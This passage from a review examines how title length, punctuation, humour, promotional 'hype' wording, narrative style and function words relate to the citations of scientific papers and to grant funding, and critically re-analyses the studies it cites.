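Less selective samples show little correlation between title length and citations. *Astrophysics Wrapped 2025* (2026), a review of the year's astrophysics preprints, found a correlation of 0.05, with longer titles cited slightly more. *The effect of a country's name in the title of a publication* (2018) cites an analysis of 650 articles in the journal *Scientometrics* that found no correlation, although a correlation of 0.05 would usually go undetected in a sample of that size. The relationship also varies greatly between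 journals. Sienkiewicz and Altmann estimate that, for a typical paper, a title one standard deviation longer went with almost 40 percent more citations in *The Lancet* but less than 4 percent more in *Nature*.

### The same authors in the same journal

Good researchers may write short titles and also attract citations for other reasons. Bramoullé and Ductor therefore compared papers by the same team of authors, controlling for journal, year, field and number of pages. Their citation data cover 161,699 economics articles from 117 journals. In their example of a team with two papers in the *American Economic Review* in 2001, the model predicts 15.3 citations by 2013 for the paper with a 39-character title and 13.6 for the one with a 122-character title.

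That is a gap of 12 percent between a very short title and a very long one. A more typical difference of 29 characters, about one standard deviation in economics, would correspond to a gap of about 4 percent. Controlling for the author team barely changed this estimate, but it reduced the association between short titles and prestigious journals by two thirds, which means much of that association comes from who writes the papers.

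A team's papers still differ in importance. Bramoullé and Ductor point out that a founding paper can have a title as short as "A Theory of Production", while later papers on the subject need longer ones. Title length would then depend on what the paper contributes. To test this, they scored each paper's novelty by how rarely its keywords had appeared together before. Adding the score to the model left the estimate for title length unchanged. However, papers with higher novelty scores had slightly fewer citations, so the score is a poor measure of the kind of importance that attracts citations.

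The relation between title length and citations may also have changed over time. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Succinct effect or informative effect*, examined more than 300,000 economics papers from 1956 to 2012. Longer titles were associated with fewer citations until 2000 and with more afterwards. They attribute the change to online search, which became the main way of finding papers around that time. A longer title, like a longer abstract, gives a search more words to match. They also found that length mattered most for less influential papers, which researchers typically find only by searching.

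Bramoullé and Ductor found no such change between 1970 and 2011. The journals they studied are well established, so readers may have found the papers without searching. Their estimates for single years are also imprecise. In one year the slope differed from the starting year's by more than three times the overall estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Later data make a general reversal doubtful. In *Pattern, Perception, and Performance*, Bornmann and Wohlrabe (2025) compared 235,330 economics articles from 2006 to 2019 with others in the same journal. Titles 29 characters longer were associated with about 6 percent fewer citations in a model of raw counts, but less than 1.5 percent fewer in a model of their logarithm. Highly cited papers carry more weight in the model of raw counts, so the gap fits Sienkiewicz and Altmann's finding that short titles do best among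 those papers, though longer titles could still help obscure ones.

### Colons, questions and three-part phrases

Of all the features of titles, the colon has the most consistent positive association with citations. *What a difference a colon makes* (van Wesel, Wyatt and ten Haaf, 2013) looked for seemingly superficial influences on citations in three subject categories, and *Perhaps You Should Use a Colon* (2026) did so for 17,114 articles on higher education. In Bornmann and Wohlrabe's data, titles with a colon, full stop, semicolon, question mark or exclamation mark were associated with about 15 percent more citations in economics and 16 percent more in medicine and the life sciences. In the 97,806 articles studied in *Authorship, titles and open access as drivers of citation performance in orthopaedics* (Migliorini, Vaishya and colleagues, 2026), those with a colon in their titles had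 0.31 more citations a year, or 11 percent of the average.

A colon often introduces the type of study, as in "a systematic review and meta-analysis". Systematic reviews in the orthopaedics data received 5.66 citations a year and case reports 0.77, but the model of title features did not control for study type. Papers with colons in their titles may therefore be cited more partly because of the type of study they report. The colon could also increase citations itself, by making room for both a memorable phrase and the search terms. The study of *Scientometrics* articles found that punctuation did not reliably predict citations.

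Migliorini and colleagues also used their model to search for the title with the most predicted citations. It had about 200 characters and five words, which would require words of about 40 letters each. This unrealistic result arose because the model treated characters and words as separate variables. Each extra character was associated with 0.023 more citations a year and each extra word with 0.183 fewer, so adding a seven-letter word and a space changes the prediction by almost nothing (8 × 0.023 − 0.183 = 0.001). In the model, then, citations rose with word length rather than title length as such, perhaps because "meta-analysis" is a long word. All the title features together explained 0.23 percent of the variation in citations.

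Bornmann and Wohlrabe focused mainly on titles that list three things, which make up about 9 percent of titles in economics and 4 percent in medicine and the life sciences. With controls for the journal, year, number of authors and length, papers with these titles had 3.5 more citations than others in economics (where the average was 25) and 32 more in medicine and the life sciences (where the average was 169).

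Experts had also rated the quality of the medical and life sciences papers. Controlling for these ratings changed the estimate from 32.31 to 32.29. That is some evidence against the explanation that better papers have three-part titles, but the ratings are coarse. Experts rated only papers they considered good or better, on a three-grade scale, and most papers had one rating.

A paper's breadth is more likely than its quality to confound the correlation. One of the examples, "Hepatitis C in pregnancy: screening, treatment, and management", covers three topics, and a researcher writing about any of them might cite it. Adding "treatment" and "management" to the title of a paper that covers only screening would not make it useful to researchers writing about treatment.

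### Species, places and acronyms

Heard, Cull and White (2023), in *If this title is funny, will you cite me?*, counted total citations and self-citations for 1,064 papers published in nine ecology and evolution journals in 2000 and 2001. Self-citations are citations by later papers that share at least one author with the cited paper. The table shows the coefficients of their best models, converted into percentages. The self-citation model omits some features because including them did not improve it.

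| Feature of the title | Total citations | Self-citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, with a colon or dash | +52% | +13% |
| Statement of the main result | +18% | not in model |
| Name of a country, state or province | +9% | +28% |
| Question | +4% | −7% |
| Humour, per point on a scale from 0 to 6 | −9% | −14% |
| Scientific name of a species or genus | −32% | not in model |
| Acronym | −41% | not in model |

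Title length made practically no difference. The tiny p-values that Heard and colleagues report for all the associations with total citations are misleading. Their Poisson model assumes that a paper with an expected 111 citations, the sample average, will usually get within about 11 of that number, but the actual counts ranged from 0 to more than 2,300. Judging by how poorly the model fits, the true margins of error are roughly ten times wider than the published ones. With margins that wide, only the associations for two-part titles and species names clearly differ from zero. The acronym result looks especially unreliable, since its margin of error suggests it rests on only about half a dozen papers.

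The result for species names is more credible because three earlier studies also found fewer citations for papers with such titles. Heard and colleagues suspect that readers wrongly take a Latin name as a sign that the paper is of narrow interest. They suspect this because researchers cite their own papers with such titles at least as often as their other work. But the same pattern would appear even if readers judged the papers correctly, since an ecologist who has spent years on one beetle will keep citing earlier papers about it, while most other ecologists have no reason to.

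Place names in titles have no consistent relation with citations. Heard and colleagues found a small positive relation, but of the other studies they list, three agree with that result and six do not. The evidence on titles phrased as questions is no clearer. In orthopaedics, such titles were associated with 0.48 fewer citations a year, about 16 percent of the average.

Titles that state the result were associated with more citations, but this association disappeared when Heard and colleagues looked only at research articles. Rewording a title to state the result can also change its meaning. For example, "Shade slows growth in oak seedlings" makes a claim that "Shade and growth in oak seedlings" does not.

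### Humour and the self-citation correction

Humour is the clearest example of how a paper's importance can confound the link between titles and citations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Funny Article Titles Garner More Citations?* describes a 2008 study by Sagi and Yechiam of more than 1,000 articles from two leading psychology journals. Graduate students rated how amusing the titles were. Articles whose titles scored more than two standard deviations above the average had 33.4 percent fewer citations, after controls for title length, number of authors, year and type of article. Sagi and Yechiam suggested that a joke may damage a paper's credibility or replace keywords that people search for.

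Subotić and Mukherjee repeated the analysis with 258 psychology articles. Articles with more amusing titles had slightly more downloads but about the same number of citations. Neither study could show whether authors save their jokes for minor papers. If they do, papers with funny titles will have fewer citations even if the jokes themselves don't reduce citations.

Heard and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a funny title from the importance of the paper. Ten people scored 2,439 titles from 0 (completely serious) to 6 (extremely funny), judging how funny the author had meant to be. When humour was considered alone, total citations fell by 4 percent for each point of the average score, and were 20 percent lower for the funniest titles than for the most serious. Self-citations were 82 percent lower. Authors do not need a title to attract them to their own papers, so Heard and colleagues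 used self-citations to measure a paper's importance. By that measure, the papers with the funniest titles were much less important, yet their total citations were only 20 percent lower.

Suppose the serious papers average 100 citations, 10 of them self-citations. The funniest would then average about 80 citations, about 2 of them self-citations. Dividing total citations by self-citations gives 10 for the serious papers and about 44 for the funniest (using the unrounded figures), so the funniest papers have fewer citations but a higher ratio. Heard and colleagues conclude that funny titles attract readers. They put the gain at 23 percent per point of humour score and describe it as a rough doubling from the lowest score to the highest.

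The size of this gain is uncertain even if the method is sound. In the models behind the table, which control for article type and other features of the title, total citations fell by 9 percent per point of humour and self-citations by 14 percent. Dividing what remains of the first by what remains of the second (0.91/0.86) gives a gain of about 6 percent per point, too small to distinguish from zero with realistic margins of error. Few titles were funny enough to test the claim. Only 60 of the 2,439 averaged more than one point, and all ten scorers saw an attempt at humour only in "Nice Snake, Shame About the Legs". Agreement among the scorers was low, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

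Self-citations also depend on much besides importance. A paper with six authors will usually have more of them than a paper with one, because six people go on to write more papers, and the models did not include the number of authors. Authors cite their earlier work on a subject if they stay with it, but not if they write a single witty paper and move on, however important that paper was. The ratio is also undefined for a paper with no self-citations.

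The study's figures for article types show how far this can distort the correction. Research articles had 1.7 times as many total citations as commentaries and other less standard pieces, but 3.1 times as many self-citations. The same division would imply that research articles get only 56 percent of the citations they deserve relative to commentaries. A simpler explanation is that researchers build on their own experiments more than on their own commentaries.

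Heard and colleagues got similar results when they analysed research articles alone, so the mix of article types did not cause the reversal. But research articles also include side projects that their authors never return to, and those may be the ones with funny titles. The self-citations are good evidence that funny and serious papers differ in ways unrelated to how readers react to the title. This weakens the case that jokes reduce citations, but it does not establish that jokes increase them, because nobody knows how closely self-citations follow a paper's importance to other researchers.

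### Titles that change before publication

A better comparison would use the same paper under different titles, and some papers do change titles between preprint and publication. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that 65.7 percent of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 later appeared in peer-reviewed venues under the same title and 11.4 percent under a different one, so about one in seven of the published papers had a new title.

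Most of the changes to titles may be small. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (2016) found that about 90 percent of titles kept nearly the same length and that the titles were very similar overall. A review of 67 studies for the Peer Review Congress, most of them on health research, found that titles were among the parts that changed most often and conclusions among those that changed least. These findings are compatible because replacing one word counts as a change but barely affects a similarity score.

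A researcher could compare a preprint's citations before and after its title changes, using preprints that kept their titles as a control group. The main problem is that a new title usually coincides with peer review, other revisions and the journal's own effect on citations. Referees may also ask for a new title because the old one claimed too much, and the paper's claims may then have changed too. Preprints that authors retitled months before submitting them to a journal would be more informative, but they are probably rare.

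Researchers can also generate alternative titles. Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026) gave ChatGPT the abstracts of 50 articles published in 2000 and compared the structure and content of its titles with those of the originals. Showing each version to a different group of readers would make this a controlled rewriting experiment.

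## Correlations between promotional wording and citations

Papers that describe their research as novel, unique or unprecedented typically have 5 to 15 percent more citations than papers that don't. Unlike the correlations for readability and title length, this one is positive in nearly all the large samples. Its cause is harder to establish, because research described as novel may well be novel, and that could itself attract citations.

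### Counting praise

Researchers usually measure promotional language, or hype, by counting words from a fixed list. Several large studies use the same 139 adjectives, which Neil Millar, Bojan Batalo and Brian Budgell picked from 901,717 abstracts of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants. They included an adjective if it expressed a value judgement and could be deleted or replaced without losing information. Besides praise for results, the list includes words that describe scale ("vast"), the researchers ("renowned") and the seriousness of the problem ("devastating").

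Counting words from a list of promotional terms ignores context. "Novel coronavirus" names a virus, "essential fatty acid" is a biochemical term, and "stellar" in astronomy means "of stars". The count therefore partly reflects a paper's topic, as a readability score does. Papers on the novel coronavirus attracted a great many citations in 2020, and counting "novel" as promotional in those papers would make hype appear more strongly associated with citations.

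To deal with context, Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues (2026), in *Hype or not?*, wrote guidelines for judging an adjective by the sentence around it:

1. An adjective that makes no positive judgement, as in "first step", is not hype, and the other steps don't apply.
2. A hyperbolic adjective, such as "revolutionary" or "groundbreaking", is hype.
3. An adjective is hype if deleting it would leave the content unchanged. "Discovered a novel gene" qualifies, because a discovery is new anyway. "This treatment uses a novel approach" does not, and neither does a claim that the sentence goes on to justify.
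4. An adjective with an intensifier, as in "truly novel", is hype.
5. So is an adjective joined to another promotional one, as in "innovative and creative".
6. In doubtful cases, the adjective is hype if the rest of the sentence is promotional.

Four annotators applied these steps to 1,300 sentences from NIH abstracts, 50 for each of 26 adjectives about novelty or rigour. At first they agreed only modestly, scoring between 0.30 and 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion they agreed on all but 30 sentences and labelled 917 of the other 1,270 (72 percent) as hype.

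The share of uses that are hype is probably lower in ordinary text, because rare words like "unparalleled" counted as much in the sample as common ones like "novel". Every use of "unparalleled" was hype, but in an earlier version of the paper, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) put the share at 36 percent for "novel" and 34 percent for "first".

Software can learn to make these judgements fairly well. BERT, a small language model that Batalo and colleagues trained on the labelled sentences, was right on 86 percent of the sentences held back for testing. Always answering "hype" would have scored 72 percent. Two researchers who had only a brief definition averaged 77 percent, and they tended not to label familiar academic phrases as hype. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, which had a definition but no training on the labels, scored at best 68 and 48 percent. Both are small models from 2024, so newer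 ones may do much better.

None of these methods detects exaggeration. Under the guidelines, "unparalleled results" counts as hype even if the results really are unparalleled. A correlation between hype and citations is therefore not evidence that exaggeration increases citations.

### Citations of published papers

The largest study of how the 139-word list relates to citations is *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 136,615 abstracts published from 1991 to 2023 in *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). The average abstract had 180 words, of which about 1.5, or 0.86 percent, were promotional.

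Each extra percentage point of promotional words in an abstract, or about two words, was associated with 14 percent more citations a year. The figure fell to 9 percent after controls for the journal, year, broad field, abstract length, number of authors, mix of institutions and positivity of the abstract. The control for positivity helps to separate promotion from cheerful wording, since the list of promotional words also includes negative ones such as "alarming".

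The average paper had 15 citations a year and had been out for 16 years. For such a paper, a 9 percent increase is 1.35 extra citations a year, or about 22 in total. Stavrova and colleagues give a total of 33.6, but they used the 14 percent increase from the model without controls.

Promotional wording predicts citations little better than readability does. An increase of one standard deviation (0.83 percentage points) in the share of promotional words corresponds to about 7 percent more citations, or a correlation of about 0.06 on the scale used earlier for readability.

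Stavrova and colleagues also report more full-text views, but their Web of Science data do not measure reading. The database records an access when a user clicks through from a paper's entry to the publisher's website or saves the entry to a reference manager. With controls, two extra promotional words were associated with 14 percent more accesses a year, or about one more for a paper that would otherwise have seven. They were also associated with 4 percent more mentions on Twitter and 5 percent more online mentions overall.

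The analysis covers only three selective journals and controls for which of them published each paper, so the result can't come from prestigious journals favouring both hype and highly cited work. It also doesn't depend on a contrast between serious research and minor items that nobody cites. But papers in *Nature* vary greatly in importance, and the control for field is crude because it has only three categories. One of them, formal and natural sciences, contains 105,177 of the papers and groups cell biology with geology, so differences between specialities could explain part of the result. As with readability, comparing only papers that these journals accepted misses any effect of wording on acceptance, and so may understate the benefit of promotional wording.

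*Gender differences in how scientists present the importance of their research* (Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena, 2019) includes ordinary journals. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 101,720 clinical articles and about 6.2 million life-science articles from 2002 to 2017 for 25 positive words, such as "novel", "promising" and "excellent". About 12 percent of articles in each set had at least one of these words. The table compares their citations with those of articles that had none, controlling for journal and year, among other factors.

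| Articles | Difference in citations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, impact factor above 10 | +13.0% | 9.5% to 16.5% |
| Clinical, impact factor 10 or below | +3.3% | −0.6% to 7.2% |
| Life sciences, impact factor above 10 | +12.0% | 10.2% to 13.8% |
| Life sciences, impact factor 10 or below | +5.7% | 5.5% to 5.9% |

Across all the clinical journals the difference was 9.4 percent. Of these figures, 5.7 percent best represents a typical paper, since 95 percent of the life-science articles appeared in journals with an impact factor of 10 or below. The estimates roughly doubled when Lerchenmueller and colleagues repeated the analysis with a count model and a second citation database, so the size of the difference is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

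The study controls for topic better than the one on *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. PubMed, the database that supplied the articles, tags each one with subject headings from a list of more than 26,000. Lerchenmueller and colleagues ranked the headings by how often they occurred with positive words and controlled for this ranking, which partly corrects for topics with stock phrases like "novel coronavirus". But "novel" appeared in 45 percent of the articles with positive words. If researchers use the word in papers as grant applicants do, most of those uses convey information rather than gratuitous praise.

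Positive words may correlate with more citations in high-impact journals because editors and referees there check claims more strictly, so the praise they allow is more often true. Readers may also be more likely to believe praise in a famous journal. Stavrova and colleagues mention a similar pattern in management research, where positive words correlated with more citations mainly in high-impact journals.

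### Differences between men and women

Both studies tested whether women's papers are cited less partly because women promote their work less. In high-impact clinical journals, 10.7 percent of articles whose first and last authors were both women used a positive word, compared with 12.9 percent of the others. Across all life-science articles, the shares were almost the same (11.4 and 11.5 percent). In *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, abstracts with a woman as first author had 6 percent less promotional language than those with a man, but the last author's gender made no difference.

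The gender gaps in promotional language are too small to explain much of the difference in citations. In the three journals, papers with a woman as first author averaged 14.1 citations a year, 19 percent fewer than the 17.4 for papers with a man as first author. The gap in promotional language was 0.055 percentage points. Even if each extra percentage point of promotional language directly caused 8 percent more citations, closing that gap would add less than half a percent to the women's citations.

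The association between hype and citations was also slightly weaker for women. With controls, an extra percentage point of promotional language was associated with 8 percent more citations when the first author was a man and about 6 percent more when the first author was a woman. Such gender differences were statistically significant in 10 of the 24 models that Stavrova and colleagues fitted for citations, accesses and public attention. More promotional language was not associated with less impact for women in any of them, so there was no sign of an outright backlash. The gender results are less certain than the main ones because a program inferred gender from first names and could not classify most of the papers' authors.

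### Grant applications

Studies of published papers can't show how hype affects selection, but funders keep the applications they reject. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. It also covered 2,649 applications to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation, all from one university. It measured hype with the same 139 words, which made up about 1 percent of the text in a typical application.

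Each extra percentage point of promotional words in an application was associated with 46 percent higher odds of funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. An increase from 1 to 2 percent, or about 29 more promotional words in an application of average length, corresponded to a rise in the estimated chance of funding from about 15 to 20 percent. The association was also positive for the two American funders. The models controlled for factors including the applicant's earlier publications, citations and grants. Length and readability had little or no relation to funding.

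Some of the words may reflect facts that the controls miss. Applicants with strong teams at well-known institutions can truthfully use listed words such as "senior", "experienced", "prestigious" and "international", and they may win more grants however they describe themselves.

Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional words also had higher innovativeness scores, which are high when an application cites pairs of journals that other work rarely cites together. Each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with an increase equal to 17.5 percent of the median score. The word list may explain part of this correlation, because it contains "interdisciplinary", "multidisciplinary" and "transdisciplinary", and research that crosses disciplines naturally cites unusual pairs of journals.

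They also estimated how many citations papers from funded applications could expect. They used the impact factors of the papers' journals, since recent papers had not had time to collect citations. The predicted average impact factor was 6.9 for applications with 1 percent promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2 percent. This fits the idea that wording affects citations indirectly, through the journals that publish the papers, but it would also arise if better projects had more enthusiastic applications.

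To explore how promotional words might work, Peng and colleagues used a computer to replace them with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique" and "necessary" for "imperative", and left the rest of the text unchanged. They did this 100 times for each application, choosing synonyms at random, and used a language model called SciBERT to score how positive the sentences sounded. Replacing every promotional word lowered the score of more than 88 percent of the National Science Foundation applications and more than 92 percent of the NIH ones.

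This is a form of controlled rewriting, but no human judged the rewritten applications. SciBERT was trained on about 1,000 sentences that three people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative, and people presumably label a sentence as positive when it contains words like "outstanding". The result therefore mostly confirms that promotional words sound positive. Positive tone also does little to explain the funding results, since it no longer predicted funding once the model included the share of promotional words. Some replacements also changed the meaning, as when "a revolutionary innovation" became the weaker "a different innovation".

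### Accurate praise or persuasive praise

These correlations have two main explanations. Authors may praise their work more when it really is more novel or important, and it may be cited more for that reason. Or the praise may persuade people to fund, publish or cite work they would have passed over if it had been described more plainly. Adding "novel" to an abstract would increase citations only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

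Grant applications with more promotional wording also tended to score higher on innovativeness, which supports the view that praise is often accurate. But in the same data, promotional wording predicted funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, while the innovativeness score did not. If the score measures novelty well, the applications with more promotional wording did not succeed because they were more novel. They might still have been better in ways the score does not measure, such as the quality of the planned methods.

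Promotional wording may also help only when a paper is highly novel. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their published referee reports. They used a language model to find the sentences in each introduction that promoted the paper's contribution, and measured novelty by unusual combinations of references. Highly novel papers with stronger promotion tended to receive more favourable assessments, while stronger promotion in moderately novel papers was associated with more disagreement among referees about how novel they were.

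This evidence suggests that calling a routine paper groundbreaking would not increase its citations much, while underselling a real advance might reduce them. However, the sample included only papers the journal had accepted, and the introductions were the final versions. Referees who doubted a claim could have had it removed, and those who liked a paper may have encouraged its authors to say more about its novelty. Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with their preprints and found the content about novelty largely unchanged in over 80 percent of cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

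The guidelines for detecting hype suggest a better test. If readers respond to the information that a method is new, "uses a novel approach" should go with more citations and "discovered a novel gene" should not. If they respond to praise itself, both should. The citation and funding studies all counted words from lists, so none of them separated these two uses of "novel". Controlled rewriting would be a more direct test, and Millar and Budgell's *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature* reports a randomised trial of the effect of hype on students.

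### The growth of promotional wording

Peng and colleagues found that promotional words in the abstracts of funded NIH applications rose from about 6,000 per million words in 1985 to 13,000 in 2020. Wilcox, in *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications*, reports a much larger rise of 1,378 percent for 130 adjectives. That figure averages the percentage increases for individual words, so words that were once very rare dominate it. If one word goes from 1,000 uses to 1,500 and another from 1 to 30, the average increase is 1,475 percent, but total uses rise by only 53 percent.

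Published papers show the same trend. In clinical journals with an impact factor above 10, the share of articles using at least one of the 25 positive words rose from 9.0 percent in 2002 to 16.9 percent in 2017. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, which covers 17 million papers, found that promotional wording has increased in all 23 fields since 2000, and markedly faster since 2023. It also found a rise in words typical of AI-generated text. The two measures overlap slightly because "groundbreaking" is on both lists.

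If all researchers use promotional language, they may gain nothing from it as a group, but each could still lose citations by giving it up. Suppose that promotional wording brings a paper 9 percent more citations than a plain paper gets, entirely by drawing citations away from plain papers. If half of all papers use it, they get about 4 percent more citations than average and the others get about 4 percent fewer. Once every paper uses it, nobody gains, but an author who stops still loses about 8 percent. Authors would then have a reason to keep praising their work, or to replace "novel" with something stronger. *Best-Worst Scaling of Hype in Biomedical Research* (2026) provides a way to track such escalation by grading 303 adjectives by promotional strength, with "novel" below "groundbreaking" and "revolutionary" above both.

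In *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, however, the advantage for individual papers has shrunk. Stavrova and colleagues found that the ratio behind the 9 percent figure fell by about 0.4 percent with each year of publication. If the decline was steady and 9 percent applies to the middle of the period, an extra percentage point of promotional words went with about 16 percent more citations for papers from 1991 but only about 2 percent more for papers from 2023. The link between promotional words and online mentions, including those on Twitter, grew stronger over the same period. Stavrova and colleagues say the link with accesses on Web of Science also grew stronger, but their coefficients show the percentage difference in accesses shrinking or staying level.

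They suggest that researchers have become more sceptical of hype since many published findings failed to replicate, while the public has not. But the link with citations could also have weakened even if readers never paid attention to the praise. If authors once reserved "unprecedented" for major results and now use it for ordinary ones, the word is a weaker sign of an important paper, so it correlates less with citations.

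Promotional language can be associated with success in grant applications even after it has become common. In the Novo Nordisk Foundation's data from 2015 to 2022, applications with the most promotional language had an estimated 21 percent chance of being funded, compared with 11 percent for those with the least.

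## Correlations between storytelling, small grammatical words and citations

Papers with story-like abstracts tend to have more citations, as do papers that use "we" more often in the introduction or use the present tense more. These correlations are somewhat stronger than those for readability scores, but they partly reflect which journals publish such papers and what kind of research the papers report.

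### Storytelling in climate research

Hillier, Kelly and Klinger (2016), in *Narrative Style Influences Citation Frequency in Climate Change Science*, collected 732 abstracts on climate change that 19 journals published in 2009 and 2010. They paid 155 crowd workers to judge the abstracts on six features that theorists associate with stories, and seven workers judged each abstract.

| Feature | What the raters looked for | Relation with citations |
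|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | Words marking cause, contrast or order in time | Correlation 0.21 |
| Connectivity | Words or ideas linking a sentence to the one before | Correlation 0.17 |
| Sensory language | Words about the senses or emotions | Correlation 0.14 |
| Appeal | A plea to the reader or a recommendation for action | Positive (p = 0.004) |
| Setting | A specific place or time | Not significant |
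| Narrator | Authors referring to themselves, as in "we" | Not significant |

An index combining the six features accounted for 5 percent of the variation in the logarithm of citations, a correlation of about 0.22. On the scale used earlier for readability, that would mean about 29 percent more citations for each standard deviation increase in the index, without controlling for the journal.

Some of these features reflect a paper's content as well as its style. For example, an abstract might say "Soil moisture fell by 12 percent. Seedling survival fell by 30 percent." Joining the sentences with "so" raises the score for conjunctions, but it also adds the claim that the loss of moisture reduced survival. Papers that can support a causal claim or a policy recommendation may attract more citations for that reason.

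The scores for conjunctions, connectivity and sensory language are also rates per word, so two causal words give a 150-word abstract twice the score they give a 300-word abstract. If raters tended to spot a similar number of these features in every abstract, journals that require short abstracts would look more narrative than they are.

### The journal as a cause or a step

The journal alone accounted for 43 percent of the variation in citations. Journals with higher impact factors published more narrative abstracts, with a correlation of about 0.79 between a journal's average narrative index and the logarithm of its impact factor. Impact factor alone accounted for 37 percent of the variation in citations, and adding the year, the number of authors and the narrative index raised this to only 41 percent. Year alone accounted for 5 percent, so storytelling probably added little once the model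 included the impact factor.

Prestigious journals publish more narrative abstracts, which explains part of the correlation between storytelling and citations. Whether that part counts as an effect of storytelling depends on why these journals publish such abstracts. If their editors prefer manuscripts that tell a story, the journal is a mediator, and storytelling earns a paper citations by helping it get in. But editors may rewrite accepted abstracts in a house style, or authors may adopt that style because they are submitting to *Nature*. The journal is then a confounder, and the same abstract would gain no citations from its style in another journal.

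Hillier and colleagues suggest that editorial policies may encourage narrative, and that *Nature* and *Science* may need it to reach readers from many disciplines. They also suggest that senior authors may feel freer to tell stories, which would make seniority another confounder. Kelly told the University of Washington that the team did not know whether top journals pick the most readable articles or whether narrative papers would be influential in any journal.

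House style clearly explains some differences in wording. In *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) analysed 122,331 articles that UK universities submitted for the 2021 national assessment. The word "we" appeared in 60.8 percent of the extracts overall, but in 99 percent of abstracts from *Nature*, 96 percent from *Science* and 94 percent from *The Lancet*. *Nature* could reach 99 percent by selection only if it rejected virtually every manuscript without the word, so a house style is much more likely. House style may not explain differences in causal conjunctions or links between sentences, which are harder to impose by rule. To settle the question, researchers would need the manuscripts as submitted, including those that journals rejected.

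Veresoglou and Agathokleous (2026), in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, scored 333 review articles from ten ecology journals with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in predefined categories. They calculated correlations within each journal and then combined them, so that differences between journals would not affect the results. Reviews with higher scores for "authenticity" (unguarded, conversational language) had more citations, and those with higher scores for "clout" (confident, high-status language) had fewer. According to the paper, these two scores accounted for 0.9 percent of the variation in citations, and the length of the review for another 1.0 percent. However, correlations that small would not normally be significant in 333 articles. The published p-values fit correlations of about 0.13 and 0.14, which would put the share for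 the two scores nearer 4 percent.

Their evidence on story structure is weaker. Reviews in the most cited quarter more often concentrated scene-setting words at the beginning and end, but this was significant only after they excluded one journal that publishes very short reviews. A decline in words such as "think" and "believe" through the review was significant only with that journal included.

### Why researchers count function words

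Sensory words and technical terms depend on a paper's topic. A paper about grief will contain emotional words whatever its style. To separate style from topic, *Style, content, and the success of ideas* (Boghrati, Berger and Packard, 2023) counted function words, such as "the", "and", "we" and "on", which carry grammar and little topic content. "We gave the pupils a test" and "The pupils took a test" describe the same event, but only the first contains "we". There are fewer than 500 function words, and they occur in papers on every subject.

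The study covered the full text of 28,774 articles published from 1990 to 2018 in leading journals in psychology, economics, political science, anthropology and sociology. For each article, it measured the share of words in each of nine function-word categories, such as prepositions, negations and personal pronouns. The models controlled for the journal, year, numbers of authors and references, and several other features. They also controlled for topic, using software that described each article as a mixture of 80 topics.

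Boghrati and colleagues then looked at personal voice, simplicity and tense. They took "a", "an", "the" and prepositions as signs of complexity because these words are common in dense professional prose. The table shows their coefficients as the percentage difference in citations for each extra percentage point of such words. An asterisk marks differences that were not significant.

| Words | Introduction and theory | Methods and results | Conclusion |
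|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "we" and similar | +7.9% | −2.9% | +0.7%* |
| "a", "an", "the" | −3.3% | −0.2%* | −0.7% |
| Prepositions | −1.5% | +2.7% | −0.4%* |

Each additional percentage point of past-tense auxiliary verbs, such as "was" and "had", across the whole article was associated with 14 percent fewer citations, while each additional point of present-tense ones was associated with 3 percent more. Boghrati and colleagues suggest that "we" makes authors seem knowledgeable when they present ideas but makes their methods seem subjective, and that the present tense makes findings seem current. They also tested voice and tense in small experiments on readers.

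These explanations came from an exploratory analysis and do not cover the strongest association, which was with common adverbs such as "actually". Each additional percentage point of these adverbs was associated with 17 percent more citations, and the study does not explain why.

### What 4 to 11 percent means

The headline result is that function words account for "4–11% of overall variance explained". This is a share of the variation in citations that the models could explain, which was less than a quarter of the total. Adding function words to the regression raised the variation it explained from 20.8 to 21.7 percent, and this gain of 0.9 percentage points is about 4 percent of 21.7. The 11 percent figure comes from a neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

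An earlier version of the study, *Style, Content, and the Success of Ideas* (Boghrati, Berger and Packard, 2022), also gives results without controls for topic and results for articles not used to fit the model.

| Model | Explained without function words | Explained with them | Share of all variation | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without topics | 12.9% | 14.9% | 2.0% | 13% |
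| Regression with topics | 20.8% | 21.7% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Same, on held-back articles | 21.7% | 22.4% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Neural network with topics | 20.9% | 23.4% | 2.5% | 11% |

Function words therefore account for about 1 to 2.5 percent of all the variation in citations. The study's other main figure, 11 to 27 percent of "language's impact", is a share of an even smaller total. Adding topics to the regression raised the explained share by 7.9 points, and the 0.9 points from function words are 11 percent of that.

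A small share of the variation in citations can still correspond to a noticeable difference between papers. If we combine the nine coefficients and ignore correlations between the types of word, a paper one standard deviation higher on the resulting style score has roughly 18 percent more citations. This is an association between papers, and the score weights the types of word in the way that best fitted these articles.

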